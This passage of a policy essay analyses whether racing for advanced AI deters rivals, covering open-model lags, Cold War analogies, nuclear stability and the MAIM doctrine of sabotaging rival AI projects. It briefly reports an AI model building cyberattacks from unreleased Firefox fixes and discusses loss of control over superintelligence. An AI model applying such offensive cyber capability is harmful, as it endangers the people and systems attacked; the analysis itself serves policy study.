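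| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber ability | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The figure for CAISI comes from release dates. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

Cyber ability probably matters most for deterrence, because hacking is the quickest way to turn AI into power. AISI estimated a shorter lag for GLM-5.2 than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for earlier open-weight models, but CAISI found the model "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that its successor can build complete cyberattacks on its own. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and whose Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model with this ability five months earlier. But Epoch AI has reported something similar.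 In its test, GLM-5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users to work out how to attack six versions, for about $1,000 each.

These lags are short enough to weaken the argument that a lead provides safety. A country three to seven months ahead cannot pause for six months and be sure of staying ahead. The lags also affect whom to deter, because once a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, criminals and small states can use it too.

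The true gap may be wider than most of these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?* used 9 public benchmarks and 8 private ones. Open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on the private ones. A likely reason is that developers can tune a model to a public benchmark or accidentally include its questions in the training data.

A more serious limit is that all these measurements cover only released models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A secret state project would not appear in the rankings at all. The three-month lag therefore applies only to Moonshot. A government laboratory in China could be well ahead of the company, or there may be no such laboratory.

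A secret project would still need chips, electricity and skilled people. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes an intelligence unit that would estimate the energy use of Chinese data centres from grid data, track chip smuggling and keep lists of important researchers. Chips seem to be the best clue. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to China and 72 percent to the United States. A hidden project on the scale of the largest American ones would take up much of China's supply, and Chinese companies would probably notice the shortage. However, smuggled chips make the estimate less certain, and a better training method could reduce the number of chips the project needed. The difficulty of monitoring such a project is also an objection to MAIM, which requires each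 side to know when to strike.

This uncertainty does not justify assuming the worst. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites evidence that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese progress in AI.

### American conduct that does not fit a race

The US government has allowed Nvidia to sell advanced chips to China, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it has not consistently adopted a racing posture. If American leaders believed that the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate the world, they would presumably not let their rival buy its main ingredient. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how the administration published "Winning the Race" but angered national security experts by resuming sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China. The administration later allowed sales of the more powerful H200.

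Some of Trump's advisers saw the race as one for market share. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". On this view, a Chinese company that buys Nvidia chips is a customer won from Huawei. Sriram Krishnan, another adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. Selling chips to China makes sense in a race for market share, but very little sense in a race for a decisive strategic advantage. The two governments' talks on AI in 2026 do not fit a single-minded race either.

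An official in Beijing could still conclude from American policy that the United States is racing. The AI Action Plan's first line says that the country is in a race. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant there said the line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

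### The German bomb

The United States has twice armed itself against a rival's weapons that turned out to barely exist or not exist at all. The Manhattan Project is the better known case. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the previous December, Germany had some of the world's best physicists, and it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over.

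Early in 1942, however, the German army concluded that a bomb would not come in time to affect the war and gave up control of the research. The United States set up the Manhattan Project that summer. For more than two years its scientists raced against a competitor that had almost dropped out. They learned this in late 1944, when an American intelligence mission called Alsos captured papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans did not even have a working reactor.

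One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the Los Alamos laboratory once he knew there was no German bomb to deter, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the first test took place in July, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. By then the project had other purposes, including ending the war with Japan and strengthening the American position against the Soviet Union. It had also cost about $2 billion, and its leaders wanted a result that would justify the spending. The shift had started long before the fear of Germany ended. In May 1943, the committee that oversaw the project had already discussed the Japanese fleet as a first target.

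The decision to start the atomic bomb project was defensible given what people knew in 1939. The mistake was going years without a way to find out whether Germany was still in the race, and having no plan for what to do if it was not. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* notes that key participants came to regret their work, and argues that a state AGI project should spend heavily on intelligence about its rival. That intelligence would help only if the government had decided beforehand what evidence would make it stop. The atomic bomb project also helped a different rival, because Soviet spies at Los Alamos sent home enough information to speed up the Soviet bomb.

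The comparison with AI is imperfect because the United States was soon at war with Germany, and war makes planning for the worst much easier to justify. The bomb also had no customers, so Roosevelt or Truman could have ended the project by cutting its funding. Frontier AI makes money, and American companies would keep competing with one another even if every official in Washington stopped worrying about China.

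### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite on a similar rocket that October. A year after the missile test, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, added to the alarm by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave some of the highest estimates, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 campaign. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because of photographs from U-2 spy planes, but he did not want to reveal the flights.

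In September 1961, pictures from the first spy satellites helped analysts reduce their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The real number was about four, so the missile gap was in America's favour.

The American build-up continued after the correction, and the Kennedy administration ordered 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev, whose bluff had failed, sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for his weakness. The exaggerated threat therefore contributed to a crisis that brought the two countries close to nuclear war.

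Part of the error was to assume that the Soviet Union would build as much as it could. It is easy to make the same mistake about AI. Aschenbrenner's argument about Chinese chips and power stations shows that China could support an enormous AI project, but it is not evidence that China has one. Cold War language has also returned. Liu and Widder recall that when DeepSeek released R1, Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment".

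A mistake about Chinese AI could last longer than the missile gap did, because satellites can photograph launch pads but can't show what is running inside a data centre. It is also in doubt whether China is trying to build superintelligence, whereas the Soviet Union was certainly trying to build a large missile force. Americans in 1958 were right about that aim but wrong about the date, and the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in numbers by about 1970. Advocates of building powerful AI can reply that the United States had a decade to spare in the missile race, and that if a lead of a few months in AI is decisive, a government that waits for proof of a Chinese project may get it too late.

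## Would an AI of one's own deter anyone?

Suppose a government builds powerful AI without waiting for proof. To deter a rival, the AI has to give the government some way to hurt the rival or frustrate its plans. The rival also has to believe that the government would act, know roughly what the AI can do, and expect to be left alone if it holds back. Nuclear weapons meet all these conditions well. Powerful AI could greatly increase a government's ability to hurt or frustrate a rival, but it does much less to meet the other conditions.

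### What the AI would do

Defending computer networks is the clearest case of denial. An AI that finds and repairs security holes before the rival can use them lowers the chance that an attack succeeds. Karl Mueller of RAND points out a weakness of denial in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers by different experts. If an attack costs almost nothing, a poor chance of success is little reason not to try. Let K be what the attacker spends on the attempt. The condition for deterrence becomes:

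pG < K + (q − r)C

As before, p is the chance of success, G is the gain, and (q − r)C is the extra punishment the attacker expects for attacking. Suppose G is 100 and the attacker expects no punishment because nobody will be able to identify it. If good defences cut p from 0.5 to 0.02, the expected gain from an attempt falls from 50 to 2. That deters an invasion that costs 30, but not a cyberattack that costs 1, which the attacker can repeat every week. Network defence must therefore be combined with some threat of punishment. AI can help make that threat too, since a system that finds security flaws in its owner's networks can also find them in the rival's.

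AI might change weapons development more than anything else, though slowly. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster. Some of the weapons developed with AI, such as mines and interceptors, would serve denial, and others, such as long-range missiles, would serve punishment. The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to the RAND volume, guesses that better targeting would favour defenders on land, because attackers have to cross open ground. But a new design deters nobody until the armed forces can use it, and Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, made a similar point to Pruet and colleagues.

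In intelligence, better warning serves denial because it makes surprise harder. An AI that can trace a covert attack to its source also helps with punishment, because it makes retaliation more likely. In command, the advantage might appear suddenly. Pruet and colleagues describe military "traps", moves that look attractive until one thinks far enough ahead. If one side's AI can plan twelve steps ahead and the other's only eight, the better planner can set a trap that closes at step ten. That would help win a war, but it would deter one only if the rival knew about the difference beforehand.

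Offsetting a rival's economic gains keeps it from becoming so much richer that it can outspend everyone on weapons. This does not itself block or punish an attack, but it protects the resources that both denial and punishment require.

Much of the denial on this list may not require winning the race or even keeping pace. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, regardless of who reaches AGI first.

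### Would the rival believe the threat?

A nuclear threat can work even if the rival doubts it, because, as Mueller explains, even a small chance of catastrophic loss is likely to worry a government. If the harm from retaliation (C) is 10,000 and the gain from attacking (G) is 100, a 2 percent chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack that would certainly succeed. A cyberattack on the rival's banks would do far less harm, so the threat of one works only if the rival thinks it much more likely to be carried out. Governments try to convince rivals with public commitments and red lines, but a rival can go right up to a red line without crossing it. Owning a better AI does little to remove the rival's doubts, which are mainly about whether the government is willing to retaliate.

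A retaliatory force must also survive the attack it is meant to deter. A large data centre is much harder to hide than a submarine and could be among the first targets. The owner can keep copies of the model in many places, an advantage over warheads, but a copy is useless without a great many chips to run it. Each copy also gives spies another chance to steal the model, and a thief would get the whole capability.

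AI loses its deterrent value faster than a nuclear warhead does. A warhead from 1960 would still destroy a city, but last year's best model may be no match for this year's. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a government that relied on AI for deterrence would have to replace it continually. The government might also need time to take control of its AI, since private companies own most of the computers. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring how long a country would take to redirect its computing power to national purposes in an emergency.

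### The trouble with a demonstration

The bombing of Hiroshima showed the world that an atomic bomb worked, but there is no equally clear way to demonstrate what an AI can do. If a government published its model's test scores, a foreign general could learn little from a high score in mathematics about whether an invasion would fail. Even physical evidence does not always persuade people. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recalls that some senior American officials refused to believe in the Soviet bomb of 1949 until they had seen intelligence beyond the radioactive samples.

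To be convincing, a government would have to show something specific, such as its AI shutting down a real radar network. But the demonstration could help the rival match or defeat the AI. The rival would learn that such an attack is possible and perhaps which line of research led to it, which could save it years of failed experiments. It could also study the intrusion and fix the vulnerability, so the same attack might not work again. If the government let outsiders test the model themselves, they could collect its answers and train their own model to imitate them, a technique called distillation.

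Rivals also learned from the atomic bomb that such a weapon was possible, but neither that knowledge nor a bomb of its own protected the Soviet Union from American bombs. A nuclear threat still works after a rival has copied the weapon, whereas an AI threat that depends on being ahead stops working once the rival catches up. A government counting on a lead must therefore choose between hiding its strength, which deters nobody, and showing it, which may shorten the lead. The choice is easier for a government that wants only parity, since a rival with comparable AI has less to learn from a demonstration.

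In any case, secrecy may not last. Britain's signals intelligence agency discovered public-key cryptography, which now helps secure online communication, years before outside researchers described it. Pruet and colleagues suggest that a good enough AI could work out such technical secrets without stealing documents.

### A promise of restraint

Two countries that can destroy each other do not need much trust, because each knows that the other would be destroyed if it attacked. Parity in AI might offer some of the same reassurance, but a decisive lead by either country would remove it.

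Mueller stresses that governments compare an attack with what they expect to happen if they do nothing. Japan went to war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and he thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in AI might feel much the same. More severe threats would not deter leaders who expected ruin either way. Mueller therefore treats reassurance and rewards as part of deterrence. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. The owner of an AI programme can offer this restraint only by accepting limits that the rival can see.

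### Fearon's case that nuclear weapons are enough

A government that already has nuclear weapons may not need its AI to meet these conditions. Fearon argues that advanced AI is unlikely to undo the main effect of nuclear weapons, which is to let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7 percent of America's, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. A huge economic advantage has not let the United States overthrow the Kim family, so Fearon doubts that an AI-driven boom would let anyone conquer a nuclear power.

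Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to wrestling, in which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. Conflict between nuclear states is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weak state fighting for its survival can outbid a stronger one with less at stake. Advanced AI would make a country stronger without making it care more about the outcome.

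AI could end this situation by making possible either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons almost simultaneously. Suppose there are 50 targets and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 50 is about 61 percent. At 99.9 percent per target it is 95 percent, which still leaves a one-in-twenty chance of nuclear retaliation. The attacker would also have to guess these probabilities, because nobody can rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, asked in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, whether a president would simply trust an AI system to have located all of China's nuclear weapons.

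Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. The other side could add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle small bombs into the country. He suggests that if smugglers can bring in huge volumes of drugs, they could also bring in a nuclear device.

A nuclear-armed state may therefore need no AI deterrent against invasion or blackmail over its vital interests. Fearon concludes that the fear of China getting AGI first does not justify an intensive arms race or a pre-emptive attack. He worries more that AI will help terrorists and other small groups make biological or chemical weapons. An AI deterrent aimed at Beijing would do little to stop such groups.

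One reply is that superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power by a method no human has imagined. Rendall and colleagues write that people guessing whether it could do so may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon answers that if AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, it would make little sense to race for it, because nobody could safely trust their own government with such power. That is a good argument against racing, but it does not show that nuclear deterrents would survive. Fearon also says he has no considered view on the danger from AI systems with aims of their own.

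Nuclear weapons protect only what their owner would risk a nuclear war for. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) notes that America's arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, and doubts that it could stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Goldstein and Salib think a United States that lost the AI race could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the world. Fearon accepts that AI-enhanced targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. So AI could still matter to a nuclear power that wants to protect distant partners, and it matters more to countries that have no nuclear weapons or cannot count on an ally's.

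### Could AI expose the submarines?

The opposing view is that disarming a nuclear power has been too expensive rather than impossible. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. The leading country could then afford several enormous projects at once. Radar satellites would look for the faint wakes of moving submarines, and underwater drones would follow any submarines the satellites found. Lasers would search for stationary submarines as deep as 200 metres in clear weather. The satellites would also find mobile launchers on land, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down any missiles that survived the first strike. More precise missiles could also carry much smaller warheads. Pimpale estimates that this could cut deaths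 in a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, which might make a government more willing to launch one.

Missile defence shows how far AI would have to cut costs to favour the defender. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender loses any spending contest. The defender would win if AI brought the interceptor down to $100,000, but that is a hundredfold reduction. The tenfold reduction that Pimpale forecasts would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile.

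Pimpale's evidence suggests that even a tenfold reduction in costs would be difficult. Research, development and administration make up roughly half to 70 percent of spending at two American rocket companies. If AI did all of that work for free, production would still cost 31 to 51 percent of the original total, so costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Further savings would have to come from production itself. Some are plausible, since a device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000 although its physical parts may cost only a few thousand. A tenfold reduction would require similar savings across most of the hardware.

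The other side would also react. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, speaking with Lalwani to 80,000 Hours, accepts that AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search for mobile launchers. But the defender can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers or drive faster, and none of this requires advanced AI. At sea, it can play recordings of submarines to confuse the attacker's sensors. A single surviving submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. According to the Modern War Institute, advanced AI could also help the defender hide, for instance by inserting false images into the attacker's satellite feed.

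Pimpale's worry has a partial precedent. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was sometimes good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters near Greenland and Iceland. Winter-Levy says this advantage was never great enough for a disarming strike. Lalwani says very rapid AI progress is highly uncertain but could change the calculation if it happened. The other side might then have no time to adapt. Pimpale adds that a lagging country could spend more on each new silo or submarine than the leader spends to counter it.

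Fearon's argument seems stronger for the next several years, because satellites and interceptors take time to build and other countries would see them going up. Pimpale's is stronger if one country gains a large lead and keeps it. A nuclear power would then have a reason to invest in AI, though mainly to keep its own weapons hidden.

Fear of a disarming strike could do harm long before such a strike was possible. A government that thought its weapons were becoming vulnerable might let more officers order a launch, or build a "dead hand" system that fires automatically after an attack. Goldstein and Salib call such measures extraordinarily dangerous because they make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. An AI programme that one country considers purely defensive could prompt a rival to take these measures, especially if it also improved that country's ability to track submarines.

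### Would faster development make relations more stable?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the RAND volume that it might help to get through the approach to AGI quickly. She thinks this is the most dangerous time, because governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot judge how close their rivals are. They may then assume the worst, as the United States and the Soviet Union often did between 1945 and 1962, with crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Once AGI arrives, it could reduce the danger by helping leaders predict how a rival might respond to sanctions or a blockade. If rivals used similar forecasts, they would be less likely to misread each other.

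Kreps assumes that governments and companies would be open enough for others to follow their progress, for example by publishing test results, and that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, disagrees with her about speed and timing in his chapter of the same volume. He predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He argues that fast development leaves less time for safety and security work, and that AI companies are far from ready to stop a capable state from stealing their models. The editors also ask whether competitive pressure would make governments less open.

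Both sides can agree that the uncertain period before AGI is dangerous, but they disagree about whether moving faster would shorten it or just make it more chaotic. Kreps's historical example seems to support her critics, because the United States built the atomic bomb in about three years and the crises she lists came afterwards. AGI's arrival may not end the uncertainty either, since CNAS warns that it might be neither sudden nor observable.

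A country trying to win would also find it hard to be as open as Kreps's argument requires. She recognises that a country that discloses its progress may lose out to one that does not, and thinks governments could open up in small steps that others can verify. That seems feasible for countries that would be content with parity, but a government relying on a secret lead has good reason to refuse.

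## Could a state deter by threatening a rival's AI project?

A government that doubts whether its own AI would deter anyone could threaten its rival's AI instead. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, proposes a plan for doing this called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. Unlike matching, MAIM is meant to stop a rival from building superintelligence at all, or at least from building it alone.

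The idea of attacking data centres to stop AI predates MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, as David Abecassis notes in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). Those airstrikes would enforce an agreement, whereas MAIM can start without one because each government would decide for itself to threaten its rival.

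### The threat and the rules around it

Suppose a government sees that a rival is close to superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of the system, it may soon be able to dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, the system endangers everyone, including the rival's allies. Waiting looks dangerous either way, so the government will want to disable the project first. Promises would not help much. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) doubt that Russia would be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

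Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research on their successors. They think other states could already stop one. Frontier AI depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. The laboratories' weak security would make this easier, and a powerful state could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

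The state would escalate in steps, from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. A mild first step would show the rival that it had gone too far and leave it time to stop.

Other measures aim to keep the standoff stable. Governments would tell each other which projects they considered intolerable, and keep talking as the technology changed. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them in ways that suggested they were preparing to seek dominance. Later they might add inspections. There is a precedent for leaving something so valuable exposed on purpose. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, partly so that each would stay vulnerable to the other.

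MAIM is one part of a three-part strategy. The second, nonproliferation, would keep advanced chips and the most dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists, who have no large data centres to threaten. The third is competitiveness, which Mazarr describes as making sure that others do not reach superintelligence first. Competitiveness in that sense is hard to reconcile with MAIM, because a government cannot easily try to reach superintelligence first while telling its rival that nobody may reach it.

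### Can rivals see enough?

MAIM requires each side to know when to strike. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, gives several reasons why a state might not know. A government that counts chips and data centres can miss a better algorithm. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said that DeepSeek's R1 had surprised them. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for intelligence reports to keep up with, and the work is spread across many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States.

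A rival cannot easily tell whether a spy is monitoring its AI programme or stealing from it, because a spy with enough access to judge the programme's progress can also steal the work. The rival also has a reason to spread false information that makes the programme look less advanced, since that makes sabotage less likely.

A government could therefore miss a real bid for superintelligence or attack a harmless project. In Arnold's example of the second mistake, the American government sees China stockpiling chips and concludes that it is pulling ahead, when China is only preparing a national cloud computing service. Such mistakes could be common even if intelligence is good. Suppose that one large project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and that analysts correctly raise the alarm over 90 percent of the real bids and wrongly over 10 percent of the other projects. Out of 1,000 projects,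 they would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two alarms in three would be false.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They say intelligence services will watch foreign AI projects whatever doctrine their governments adopt, and a frightened government might attack on poor evidence even without such a doctrine. They are partly right, but if a government has announced that it will attack when it sees a certain kind of project, its officials will find it harder to ignore a doubtful warning.

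"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, also expects the threat to give governments the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular. The threat has force only if a government can see whether its rival has crossed the line. It needs inspections to see that, but would get them only after the threat had worked. The government could instead threaten something else, such as harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI, but most states would treat that as blackmail and resist it. So the objection stands unless governments accept inspections for some other reason.

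### Where would the red line be?

Abecassis tests MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line. The rival must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing it, and the threatening government must be able to monitor the line and explain it. The rest are the usual requirements that the threat be believable and painful enough, and that the rival weigh the consequences of its actions.

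He thinks the red line is MAIM's main weakness. Fully automated AI research is very late to draw it, because a rival could move from permitted software work to a decisive advantage before anyone responded. The rival could also approach the line in steps each too small to justify an attack. It might even cross the line by accident, because a model that is very good at programming is probably good at AI research too. Developers cannot predict exactly how good it will be, and they can often improve it after training.

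Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. The generals have not said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid.

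The comparison with the power grid is loose. The point at which America would retaliate is vague, but a national blackout would be obvious, and no company causes one in the ordinary course of business. AI companies do automate more of their research in the ordinary course of business, because it saves time and money, so a government could be attacked for something it did not know its companies had done.

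MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Outsiders can detect a chip factory far more easily than they can judge a research programme. But an early line would forbid a great deal of harmless AI, and MIRI acknowledges that it would delay some of AI's benefits. Accepting those losses is reasonable for people who want to prevent advanced AI altogether, but it is much harder to ask of a government that only wants to stop its rival from winning.

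### Would sabotage stop a project or only delay it?

Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a country can rebuild a destroyed data centre or train its models elsewhere. Future AI may also depend less on a few large sites. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. He also reports that in tabletop exercises, the players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects. He has seen this slow projects but not stop one, in what he admits is a small sample.

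The threat of delay may not deter a state that values superintelligence highly enough. Suppose a state values it at 1,000 and would have to spend 50 on the attempt. If sabotage cuts its chance of success from 80 percent to 20 percent, the attempt is still worth 200, four times the amount spent. Sabotage alone would deter the state only if it cut the chance of success below 5 percent. At 20 percent, the threat would have to include more than 150 of expected harm beyond the loss of the project.

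Abecassis reaches the same conclusion without the numbers, arguing that MAIM would probably have to rely on punishment because the prize is so large. Punishment is usually more dangerous than deterrence by denial, which MAIM resembles. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND made the related objection that a state gains little by halting its programme, because it would lose roughly as much to sabotage.

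Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined rival might race anyway, but they think the threat would still push it towards less risky research methods and force it to spend money on protection. They add that if the rival ignored repeated warnings, other states would have clear evidence of its intentions and could justify harsher measures. The first two effects seem plausible and useful. The third is a strange benefit for a deterrent, because it gives states a better excuse for war.

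Delay matters more when the race is close. If Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones, a six-month delay could erase the American lead even if the American project survived. One of MAIM's defenders, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, counts stealing a rival's model as a kind of maiming attack because it also narrows the gap. Theft may well work better than destruction, but it leaves two countries with the dangerous system instead of none, which makes it a policy of matching the rival's AI.

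It is uncertain how long a state could delay a rival's AI project. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that frontier development still depends on a few vulnerable places. For now, sabotage could probably cause some delay. The delay would shrink as computing spread across more sites, and fear of sabotage gives developers a reason to spread it.

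### How sabotage could turn into war

MAIM's name recalls Mutual Assured Destruction, or MAD, in which neither nuclear power can attack the other without suffering devastating retaliation. According to Wildeford and Delaney, MAD works because a nuclear attack is unmistakable and visible in time to respond, the victim knows who launched it, and the victim's weapons would very probably survive and reach their targets. Both sides also understand this. AI projects and attacks on them have few of these features.

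Hendrycks and Khoja consider this the wrong test, because MAIM does not depend on retaliation. A government acts before a project becomes dangerous, and the fear of sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who would carry it out. They compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. This answers the complaint about attribution, but it concedes that MAIM relies on striking first, which is a more important problem. Mazarr argues that this inverts the logic of MAD, since the Cold War was stable because neither side could gain by striking first. He and his two RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

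Iran is also a discouraging example. Although it had no nuclear weapons, it hit back during its conflict with the United States by bombing Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. China could do far more damage. Wildeford and Delaney note that America's 2018 nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If American leaders expected this, the Chinese threat would not deter them.

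Starting with small attacks is supposed to solve this problem, since a government can show its resolve without going straight to missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage can deter without anyone knowing who did it, and that early sabotage can show a rival what the saboteur will not tolerate. These claims contradict each other, because the rival can learn this only if it recognises the sabotage and knows who was responsible. An unexplained fault in a data centre would not show the United States what Beijing will tolerate. If China openly admitted the attack, the message would be clear, but an American president would be under pressure to retaliate.

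Mazarr doubts that a decisive moment will come. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so that no single advance lets one country dominate. He proposes mutual restraint instead, in which both governments would promise not to attack each other's AI, stay roughly level and make their societies harder to damage. Defenders of such threats reply that a recursion, in which AI builds better AI, could turn a short lead into a large advantage in power. Nobody can yet settle whether progress will be gradual or sudden, and Mazarr allows that leaders who expect a sudden jump might act on that belief even if it is wrong.

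Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, later put rough probabilities on the whole sequence:

| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps hold |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence | 70% |
| China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

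The product of these probabilities is about 25 percent, which Delaney presents as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. But the second step already includes a six-month delay, so the chance of that delay is 42 percent on Delaney's numbers. The 25 percent is the chance that the United States then backs down as well. That leaves about a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show how likely the dangerous outcome can be even for someone who thinks the United States would probably show restraint.

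### When do states attack to stop a rival's rise?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, consider whether the race for AGI makes war more likely. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, lists the four variables in their framework:

- how the balance of power is likely to shift
- how well an attack or other preventive measure would work
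- what it would cost
- whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway

The danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think the change will be fast and the first country's advantage will last. It is lower if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a country that is behind can hope to catch up.

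The history of nuclear weapons shows how these variables can conflict. In 1963 the Kennedy administration considered action against China's nuclear programme and sounded out Moscow about it. The shift in power was worrying, but an attack might have started a war and would probably only have delayed the bomb. President Johnson decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Israel made the opposite choice in 1981, when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. Its leaders expected Iraq to threaten them with any bomb it built, and Iraq could do little in return. Iraq responded with a larger, secret weapons programme, whose scale inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. MAIM carries a similar risk, since an attack on a visible AI project could lead to a hidden one.

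Burdette and Demelash conclude that preventive war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to start one to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a monopoly. A plausible explanation is that a country with AGI would know what AGI can do and might have better means of attack. In MAIM's main scenario, by contrast, a country that is behind attacks the leader. If Burdette and Demelash are right, winning the race would not end the danger of war, because the winner would then be tempted to attack the next country close to building AGI.

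Beliefs about AGI already seem to affect what people recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises on how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Participants who thought AGI gave its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Clark concludes from research on preventive attack that telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack. This is also a problem for MAIM, because leaders will make the threat only if they take superintelligence seriously, and those who do may be frightened enough to attack.

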